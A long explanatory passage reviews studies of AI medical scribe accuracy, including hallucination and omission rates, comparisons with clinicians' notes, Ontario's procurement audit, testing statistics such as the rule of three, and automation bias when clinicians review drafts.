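*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a much higher rate. Biro's team turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud to two commercial scribes. They read each script to each scribe twice, with a different resident playing the doctor each time, which produced 44 notes. The residents found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per note, and about 70% of the notes had at least one. The residents had just read out the whole conversation, which probably made omissions easier to spot. The team did not grade the errors by seriousness.

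Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured error rates by sentence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, mostly to compare prompts and ways of drafting notes with GPT-4, an older model. Fifty doctors helped check the resulting 450 notes against the transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%). All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing an AI scribe.

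The 1.47% rate is much lower than 31%, but it is a share of sentences, and the average note had 29 sentences. The notes averaged 0.42 unsupported sentences (191 in total) and 3.8 omissions each. The unsupported sentences were clustered, so fewer than 42% of notes contained one. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Those 25 notes had 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 when the model wrote the notes directly from the same transcripts. The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad designs, including some that no vendor would sell.

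The word "hallucination" also covers different kinds of error. Asgari and colleagues used it for any unsupported statement. Only 43% of the hallucinations they counted were outright fabrications, and another 30% reversed something said in the consultation, such as recording a symptom the patient had denied.

| Study | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes | 31.3% had a verified error |
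| Taylor and colleagues | Notes | 32% lost points for an error |
| Biro | Notes | 70% had an error |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the note | 1.47% had no support |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the transcript | 3.45% were wrongly left out |

Early tests of ChatGPT add another denominator, the clinical case. A review titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* lists one test that found 23.6 errors per case. Converting that figure into the share of notes with errors would require knowing how the errors were distributed across the notes.

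Figures that give one type of error as a share of all errors cause the most confusion, particularly for omissions. In Biro's experiment, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, compared with only 23.1% of errors in the census by Fox and colleagues. The share also depends on how many other errors there are, so the lower figure doesn't show that the newer scribes leave out less. If a vendor eliminated all fabrications and changed nothing else, its omission share would rise.

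The models that Fox and colleagues used also accepted only 6.1% of the candidates from the pass that searched for omissions, compared with 24.6% from the pass that searched for fabrications. Confirming that a statement has no source in the transcript is easy, but calling something an omission requires a judgement about what the note should contain. The models also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which accounted for a quarter of the 40 rejections that the team examined. A doctor might still consider an allergy omitted if it isn't listed under "Allergies".

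The disagreement mostly disappears when the rates are calculated per note. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and the physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported omissions in 18%. Both figures are probably too low, because doctors forget what a note left out and language models are poor at noticing omissions.

### Comparison with notes written by people

None of these error rates shows whether a scribe's notes are worse than a clinician's. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly. An AI scribe and a specialist doctor each wrote a note from recordings of 97 outpatient visits, and two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. The clinicians marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes.

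Suki AI made the scribe, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. Because Suki had an interest in a good result, an unfavourable finding about its own product is somewhat more believable. The raters also found the AI notes slightly less accurate but more thorough, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%.

The doctors who wrote notes for this study had not attended the visits and worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the scribe. They could replay a passage they had missed, unlike a doctor typing from memory at the end of a clinic, but they lacked anything a doctor would have seen in the room. One doctor wrote all the notes for each specialty, so a single careless or careful writer could have shifted the result. Reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about hallucinations, so a harmless embellishment and an invented diagnosis counted the same. The 20%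 rate for doctors' notes may partly reflect how readily the reviewers said yes.

Other comparisons point in different directions:

- *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient trial. The AI notes scored slightly lower than the clinicians' for accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5, but higher for thoroughness, at 4.56 against 3.94.
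- In one of their experiments, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.
- In a Veterans Health Administration comparison, human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five test cases, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*.

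Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than reported human error rates. They cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. One of their two best prompts produced 10 major and 74 minor omissions in 25 notes. That is 3.4 omissions per note, which is not far below the human figure.

AI drafts are probably more complete than hurried human notes in many settings and somewhat more prone to unsupported statements. This conclusion is weak, and none of these studies compared serious errors in signed AI notes with those in the notes the same clinicians would otherwise have written.

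### How many of the errors are serious

Taylor and colleagues come closest to measuring serious errors as defined here. Their physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected, with 4 and 5 meaning a potentially serious or imminent risk. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, although with so few cases the true share could easily be 3% or 8%. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Another told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned.

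The physicians gave a 4 or 5 to 23 of the 142 errors they scored (16%). Those 23 errors average 0.065 per draft, about three times the 0.02 in the invented example used earlier to estimate injuries.

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were much more common, so there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that concentrated on hallucinations because each one is more likely to be major would have been looking for less than a quarter of the major errors. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported a more even split of nine serious hallucinations and seven serious omissions, perhaps because they forgot some omissions.

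Fox and colleagues report a far higher proportion, with 476 of 617 graded findings (77%) rated critical. Their method had already removed most of the unimportant candidates, and "critical" included any error that would plausibly change what a clinician did, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of scribe errors are dangerous. When two human reviewers regraded samples, one rated some findings as more severe than the original grade, and the other rated some as less severe.

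Small slips in wording can produce the most serious errors. Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The patient and her doctor decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

### What is known about injuries

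Almost nothing is known about how often these errors injure patients. Fox, Biro and Asgari and their colleagues tested scribes on simulated or scripted consultations, so the errors could not hurt anyone. Taylor and colleagues studied real visits, but their physicians rated the harm an error might do if uncorrected, and the team did not follow patients to see what happened. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of AI summaries of medical text more broadly, only one of which analysed the harm that errors could cause.

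The injury estimate depends heavily on how often a missed error injures someone. At 0.065 serious errors per draft, 1,000 drafts would contain 65, and clinicians would miss 26 of them if, as assumed before, they miss 40%. If 5% of the missed errors injure someone, there would be 1.3 injuries per 1,000 notes. If 0.1% do, there would be 0.026, or one injury in about 38,000 notes. Nobody has measured which percentage is closer to the truth, for either AI-written or handwritten notes.

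Incident databases do not reliably show whether scribe errors injure patients. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) classifies an audit of scribes in Ontario as an incident involving physical injury, but an AI system wrote that classification and inferred the harm from the auditor's findings about errors. A lack of reported injuries does not show that scribes are safe either. A speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* points out that many AI-related safety problems go undetected unless a user happens to report them, and that many organisations have no consistent way to trace an incident back to an AI system.

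Injuries may also occur far from the original note. The people treating the woman in the penicillin case, for example, would probably record a reaction to amoxicillin and might never learn that an AI scribe had left out her allergy. Klang (2026) argues that researchers should measure safety after clinicians have signed a note and others have reused it.

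## What can testing before deployment find, and what does it miss?

Testing before deployment can keep a bad scribe away from patients altogether, which monitoring and manual review cannot do. It also gives a hospital its first estimate of the "serious errors per note" term in the injury formula. How much testing protects patients depends on which visits the hospital includes, how it scores the notes, and whether it acts on a bad result.

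### The steps of a test programme

A thorough programme would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital writes down who will use the scribe, for which kinds of visit and in which languages, and lists the ways a wrong note could injure those patients. A clinic that treats people by telephone would list invented examinations, which Fox and colleagues found in notes from two of three scribes.
2. Staff run visits through the scribe. Some are scripts that actors read aloud, and others are recordings of real visits.
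3. Clinicians compare each note with what happened in the visit and grade the errors by seriousness.
4. Staff repeat some of the visits with background noise, masks, different accents or several people talking.
5. A small group of clinicians uses the scribe with real patients for a limited time and checks every note in full.

Scripts let the hospital test specific hazards. A script based on the penicillin case would have the patient mention her swollen throat late in the visit, while the doctor is talking about blood pressure. In other scripts, a patient could correct a dose or a daughter could describe her own diabetes. Whoever writes the script knows which facts belong in the note, so there is no dispute afterwards about what the patient said. But scripts contain only the hazards that somebody thought of, and actors probably interrupt each other less than patients and doctors do. Recordings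 of real visits partly make up for these limits.

In the fourth step, it helps to change one thing at a time. If a scribe handles a script well in a quiet room but badly beside a busy corridor, the noise probably caused the difference. Staff need to run each version more than once, because a scribe can write different notes from the same conversation.

A pilot tests the scribe on real, unscripted visits, but it reveals errors only in the notes that clinicians rate. In the University of California, Davis pilot described earlier, they rated fewer than 5%. A pilot also exposes real patients to errors, so a cautious hospital could have clinicians keep writing their own notes at first and use the scribe's drafts only for comparison.

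### Metrics and pass marks

To decide whether a scribe passes, a hospital has to turn these comparisons into numbers. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, lists possible measures in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. These four bear most directly on harm:

| Measure | What it counts | Suggested value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety error rate | Errors that could cause moderate to severe harm | Well below 3.0 per visit in drafts |
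| Clinically significant error proportion | Notes with at least one error that could affect care | No known errors at sign-off |
| Medical term recall | Medical terms in the transcript that the system captures | At least 90% |
| Word error gap | Difference in speech recognition errors between groups of speakers | At most 10 or 15 percentage points, depending on the groups |

CHAI warns that these are reference points and that each hospital should set its own thresholds. This matters most for the first row, where the reference value of 3.0 is the average number of potentially harmful errors per case that five scribe products made in a 2025 simulation. A scribe that made 2 such errors per visit would be well below that value and still be dangerous. The physicians in the Davis pilot reported only 0.065 serious errors per draft, although their definition of a serious error was probably narrower.

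For the second measure, CHAI suggests comparing the share of *notes* with a significant error against a 26.3% error rate for *key elements*. The two percentages have different denominators, so a hospital that compared them directly could reject a scribe that was better than the ones in the simulation.

A system with high recall can also make dangerous omissions. If a transcript contains 20 medical terms and the system captures 18, its recall is 90% even if one of the missing terms is penicillin. CHAI therefore asks hospitals to report allergies, medications and other categories separately, and to escalate any missed high-risk item.

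The limits on word errors allow large differences between patients. Suppose the software gets 5% of words wrong for one group of speakers and 14% for another. The 9-point gap is within the stricter limit. CHAI also suggests dividing the lower accuracy by the higher and aiming for at least 0.90. In this case, 86% divided by 95% is 0.91. The software meets both targets even though the second group's transcripts contain nearly three times as many errors. CHAI also asks hospitals to report the ratio of error rates, which would reveal the problem. Since many transcription errors never reach the note, a hospital should also compare the finished notes across groups.

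### Scoring a note out of 50

Many studies score each note's overall quality with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* lists the original nine items as up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. A rater reads a description of the ideal note for each item and scores the note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Studies of AI scribes often use a modified version that replaces "up-to-date" with "free from hallucination" and "free from bias", making ten items and a total score between 10 and 50.

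The total is a poor measure of safety because every item counts equally. Suppose a note gives ten times the right dose of a drug but is otherwise excellent. A rater might take two points off for accuracy and award 48 out of 50. A clumsy, repetitive note with every fact right could easily score lower. Suki, the scribe company whose product Palm and colleagues compared with doctors, now also warns that a well-organised note can score well despite a wrong dose.

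Raters also disagree about how good a note is. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) had three experienced Australian general practitioners score the same 20 notes from simulated consultations, 16 by AI scribes and 4 by doctors. One rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27, and another gave them 46. That 19-point gap is much larger than the 7-point gap between the best and worst of the five note-writers.

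The team measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores reflect real differences between notes and close to 0 when they mostly reflect differences between the raters. It was 0.58 for the total score, 0.88 for thoroughness and 0.75 for accuracy, but only 0.30 for freedom from hallucination. These figures are for the average of three raters' scores. If a hospital had one doctor score each note, a standard conversion gives about 0.3 for the total score.

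Agreement was no better in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, where pairs of doctors scored AI summaries of 31 telephone calls on eight PDQI items. They gave identical scores 62% of the time, but two raters will often match by chance if most scores are high. The average weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19.

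Earlier research found the PDQI-9 reliable, so the problem may come partly from the new items and the brief training studies give raters. Having every rater score every scribe would at least prevent one harsh rater from lowering only one scribe's score. But adding raters cannot make the total score sensitive to a single dangerous error, so a hospital that uses the PDQI-9 still has to count serious errors separately.

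### Noise, masks and accents

Ashok Reddy and colleagues ran the Veterans Health Administration comparison mentioned earlier, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five standardised primary care visits, with trained actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the recordings, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes on the modified PDQI-9 without knowing who or what had written them. Six raters scored each note, and each case had three human notes, Federal Practitioner reports.

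The clinicians' lead over the AI scribes varied widely between the cases. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* gives the scores for three of the cases, and Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) adds those for the two cases with accents.

| Case | Sound | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
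| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | No added difficulty reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three gaps were statistically significant, but the two in the accent cases were not. The lowest possible total is 10, so the AI notes' score of 20.3 for the noisy visit is an average of about 2 out of 5 on each item. Across all the cases, the AI notes' largest deficits were in thoroughness (1.23 points out of 5), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), according to HealthDay. The AI notes also scored 0.9 points lower for freedom from hallucination.

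A clinic with a noisy waiting area or thin walls should take the back pain result seriously. But noise, masks and accents each came with a different medical problem, so the study cannot separate the effect of the sound from the difficulty of the case. The heart failure visit had no reported sound problem, yet its gap was larger than those in the accent cases.

The small gaps in the accent cases are weak evidence that scribes treat all speakers equally. With three human notes per case, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also compared the scribes with people who heard the same accents and may have struggled with them too. A hospital could find out whether an accent makes a scribe's notes worse by having speakers with different accents read the same script.

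Hospitals rarely publish results broken down by language and demographic group. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six published evaluations of scribes in routine use and found none that did so. One person chose this small sample, and hospitals may have done such analyses privately. Ekstrom proposes testing the stages of the software in order, which would show where a disparity begins. Testers would first compare word errors by accent, dialect and language, then check whether the scribe attributes statements to the right speakers, and finally count omissions in the notes. Evidence on visits with interpreters is particularly scarce, although every statement in such a visit passes through a third speaker.

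The patient's age may also matter. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency department visits. The AI and human notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. One possible reason is that a parent often speaks for the child, which gives the software another voice to identify. A hospital that tested only adult visits would have missed this weakness.

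Foo and colleagues found the opposite of Reddy's result. All four AI scribes scored higher overall than the doctors, averaging 40 to 45 against the doctors' 38, although the difference could be due to chance. Each scribe had its own external microphone, while the doctors had to talk to the patient, examine them and write the note. Reddy's clinicians only had to write from a recording, without the pressures of a real clinic. Scribes may therefore look worse when a test gives them bad sound and gives clinicians good working conditions, and better when it does the reverse. Testing in the hospital's own rooms, under its usual working conditions, would avoid both problems.

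### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

A test can also find serious errors and have almost no effect on the decision that follows. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved AI scribes that doctors could buy starting in 2025. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the evaluators' comments and found that all 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with at least one kind of inaccuracy.

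| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one of the two tests | 17 of 20 |
| Mental health issues or key details missing across both tests | 6 of 20 |

The invented details included blood tests and a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned, and a statement that there were "no masses found". That statement could falsely reassure a later doctor, because no examination had taken place.

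The percentages are shares of vendors, not of notes, so the finding that 60% of the products recorded the wrong drug does not mean that these scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of visits. A single drug name that was unclear in the audio could have caused many of these errors. Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate or rank the products, but they were enough to show that every product needed a closer look.

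Supply Ontario's scoring made that unlikely. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero there and still win approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The procedure also gave vendors a way to cheat. They produced the notes away from the evaluators and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times. If a scribe gets a drug name wrong half the time, a vendor that makes three attempts has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one correct version to submit. The audit reports no evidence that any vendor did this.

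For bias, vendors only had to describe their controls. Supply Ontario did not ask for test results showing how the scribes handled different accents.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying the existing balance was appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, but said this was to emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy. It also agreed to require results of bias testing and to "consider" live demonstrations. By August 2026 the government said it had acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The auditor will follow up after two and five years.

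The C.D. Howe Institute considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes. Ontario's purchasing was not disciplined, so catching errors depended mostly on the doctors' review. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* reports that doctors had also been assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions". A doctor who took this to mean that the notes were accurate might check them less carefully, so a weak test with official approval could be worse than no test.

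### When the answer key is wrong

Ontario's evaluators judged notes against recordings with known content. Many researchers instead score a scribe's note by its similarity to a "reference note" that a clinician wrote about the same visit. This works only if the reference note is right.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 reference notes from two public test sets of simulated consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, not counting valid paraphrases. The 53 PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 each, and the 45 ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1.

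Missing facts made up 56% of the PriMock57 discrepancies. Others included errors and tentative statements recorded as certain, such as a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion," which became a definite diagnosis.

The audit checked whether facts in the transcript were carried over into the note. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a good, concise note can leave some of them out, so these numbers are not an error rate for doctors. They graded 345 of the PriMock57 discrepancies as critical, more than six per note, which suggests a demanding standard. They also make evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that the usual method is flawed. But even if most of the discrepancies were harmless, the rest would be enough to distort a test.

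Suppose the reference note in the penicillin case leaves out the allergy. A scribe that records the allergy correctly may lose points for adding something that isn't in the reference, and so score lower than a scribe that leaves it out, even though the note without the allergy is more dangerous.

Some studies treat the clinician's note as correct by definition, so they cannot detect fabrications in it. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, the physician's note automatically received 5 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, and AI raters scored the other notes by comparison with it.

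The alternative is to build the answer key from the conversation. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in each transcript and checked the method on consultations they had written themselves. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Someone still has to decide which facts matter. Two AI models grading the same details agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With written grading rules, a different pair of models reached 0.66. A hospital's human graders would probably benefit from written rules too.

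A transcript is also an incomplete answer key, because it lacks what the doctor saw or thought but didn't say. In Foo's study, a doctor who said "let's get some blood tests done" listed the specific tests in the note, and raters counted this as a hallucination. The doctor presumably knew which tests to order, whereas the same list from an AI scribe would have been a guess. An answer key for real visits therefore needs both the recording and the clinician's own account, written soon after the visit.

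### What 300 clean notes prove

Suppose a hospital does all this well, tests 300 notes and finds no serious error. The true rate could still be close to 1%.

If a share *p* of all notes contain a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes are all free of one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So a scribe with a serious error in 1% of its notes would still pass a 300-note test about one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally treat a rate as ruled out only if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. This gives the "rule of three":

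highest rate not ruled out ≈ 3 / n

| Notes tested, with no serious error found | Highest rate not ruled out | Notes with a serious error per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit. But to show that serious errors affect fewer than 1 note in 10,000, a hospital would have to check about 30,000 notes without finding a serious error. At ten minutes a note, that would take clinicians 5,000 hours.

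A much smaller test is enough to find a problem in scribes with error rates like those seen so far. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 5.3% of drafts had an error that the physicians rated as potentially serious. At that rate, a test of 60 notes would include at least one such draft about 96% of the time. A small test can therefore be enough to reject a poor scribe, but not to show that a scribe is safe.

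The rule of three also assumes that reviewers find every serious error. If they find only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, so if they find none in 300 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. This matters most for omissions, which reviewers easily overlook.

The 300 notes also have to come from separate visits. Running 30 scripts ten times each produces 300 notes, but if the scribe can handle all 30 conversations, the repeats provide little evidence of how it would perform on a new one.

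The limit is much higher for small groups of patients. If 15 of the 300 visits used an interpreter and all 15 notes were clean, the serious error rate for such visits could still be as high as 18%. Ekstrom recommends including more multilingual and interpreted visits than a random sample would contain. If a hospital tested 150 of them and all the notes were clean, the limit would fall to 2%.

### Changes after the test

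These calculations apply only to the version of the scribe that the hospital tested. Vendors can replace the speech recognition, the language model or the instructions that shape the note, and any of these changes could introduce new errors. Foo and colleagues expected several new models to have come out by the time their paper appeared. Updates may well improve scribes, but tests of an earlier version cannot show whether they have.

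A hospital can keep its test recordings and run them through each major update before clinicians receive it. Comparing old and new notes from the same visits makes changes easier to spot than testing a fresh sample. This works only if the vendor announces updates and has not used the recordings to tune its product. A scribe tuned on those recordings might do better on them but no better on new visits. Hospitals have to rely on monitoring in use to catch changes that a vendor makes without notice.

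The setting can also change after testing. A hospital may test a scribe in routine adult appointments and later use it in paediatrics, on home visits or on a ward where several people talk at once. If results on CHAI's speech measures differ widely between groups, the hospital should pause expansion to the affected patients. The same caution makes sense for a setting where the hospital never tested the scribe, even if it has performed well elsewhere.

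Most tests also leave out the clinician who will edit the draft. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-product simulation that CHAI cites, told Federal Practitioner that Reddy's study did not examine the edited note that would enter the chart. A scribe that makes more errors than another could still lead to safer signed notes if clinicians could spot its errors more easily. To compare two products, a hospital could give clinicians drafts from both under normal time pressure and count the serious errors left in the signed notes.

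## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review and sign?

Usually the clinician who saw the patient is the only person who checks an AI scribe's draft before it enters the record. The injury formula includes the share of serious errors that clinicians miss in this review, which the earlier examples set at an invented 40%. Nobody appears to have measured the real share for scribe notes in routine care, but experiments on similar tasks suggest it could be well above 40%.

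### What a careful review involves

To review a draft properly, a clinician has to remember the visit, check every statement against that memory, and recall without prompting any relevant facts the draft leaves out.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine who used Abridge in outpatient clinics. The clinicians described correcting a wide range of errors. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to discuss it. Some drafts kept a patient's first account of the symptoms after the patient had clarified it, and others turned a doctor's "possibly" into a definite diagnosis.

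Clinicians also added "pertinent negatives", which are relevant symptoms or illnesses that the patient had denied. If a patient has a severe headache, for example, the absence of fever and a stiff neck helps to explain why the doctor did not suspect meningitis. Omitting these negatives does not make a draft false, but a later reader cannot tell whether the doctor asked. Nearly all the clinicians interviewed had used the scribe for more than 50 visits, so their accounts are good evidence of what regular users notice. Problems that these clinicians missed would not appear in the interviews.

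A note can mislead even when every fact in it is right. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that a draft may give minor facts too much weight, or present findings in an order that implies reasoning the doctor never did. To fix this, the doctor has to reconsider the whole note instead of checking it line by line.

*For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time. Spending 40 seconds longer on each of 20 notes would use up that saving. Resident physicians saved 94 minutes, which leaves them more time to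 check drafts, but they are still in training and have less experience to draw on when they do.

### Automation bias and falling vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, says the bias gets worse under time pressure and heavy workloads, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy AI scribes. AHRQ also describes a "vigilance decrement", in which people become less watchful over time because a system rarely fails.

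A more reliable scribe can make the remaining errors harder to catch because doctors become less vigilant. In the University of California, Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts had a potentially serious error, so a doctor signing 20 notes a day would see about one such draft every day. If the rate fell to 1 in 1,000, the doctor would see one about every ten working weeks. During those weeks, careful reading would take time and find nothing serious, and skimming would seem to work just as well. A doctor who then missed the error would probably never find out. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since absurd ones are the easiest for vendors to find and fix.

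An experiment with mammograms gives some idea of how strong automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

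Doctors trained in AI are vulnerable too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

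The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations appeared in only three. If they did harm only in those three, the drop there was about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it was not enough to prevent the drop.

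Both experiments tested diagnosis, not note review. A doctor diagnosing a case can recheck the image or case description, while a doctor signing a scribe's note relies mostly on memory. The signing doctor was at the visit, however, and may recognise a false statement at once. The experiments are therefore good evidence that doctors defer to faulty AI output, but they don't show how often doctors catch errors in notes.

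### Errors planted in patient messages

Biro's team, which ran the scripted test of two scribes described earlier, also did an experiment that is closer to sign-off review. In 2025, they showed 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained significant errors.

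Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%). On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without edits, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edited draft has therefore not necessarily been checked well.

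In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians still said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each, so they missed most errors of both kinds. The similar rates are surprising because many people assume that clinicians are worse at catching omissions than false statements. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), for example, gives this assumed difference as one reason to judge scribes mainly by how much they leave out.

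The result may not hold for clinical notes. The study used only four flawed drafts, so the comparison could have depended on which errors the team chose. The physicians could also reread the patient's message to check whether a reply had overlooked a symptom, but a doctor who signs a scribe's note usually cannot replay the visit. Omissions could easily be harder to catch in notes, even if they were no harder to catch in these replies.

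Other differences between the tasks make it hard to say whether doctors would do better or worse when reviewing notes. The physicians had never met the patients, and catching some of the errors depended more on medical knowledge than on memory. They may also have taken less care because no real patient was at risk. But 22% of the drafts contained a significant error, so the physicians had more chances to become suspicious than a doctor with a fairly reliable scribe would.

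If clinicians miss two-thirds of the serious errors in notes as well, review protects patients much less than in the earlier examples. At the Davis rate of 65 serious errors per 1,000 drafts, 43 would remain in the signed notes, compared with 26 if clinicians missed 40%.

When clinicians already miss many errors, however, there is less room for complacency to cancel out an improvement in the scribe. They cannot miss more than 100%. So a new version of a scribe leaves fewer errors in signed notes, however carelessly clinicians read, whenever

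new error rate ÷ old error rate < share of errors missed before the change

Suppose an update halves the 65 errors to about 33. If clinicians used to miss two-thirds of the errors, 43 reached the record before the update, and at most 33 can now, even if everyone stops reading the notes. If they used to miss 40%, the number reaching the record could rise from 26 to 33 if everyone stops reading. This calculation counts errors, not injuries, so it would be misleading if the remaining errors were more dangerous than the ones the update removed.

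### What researchers have measured in notes and summaries

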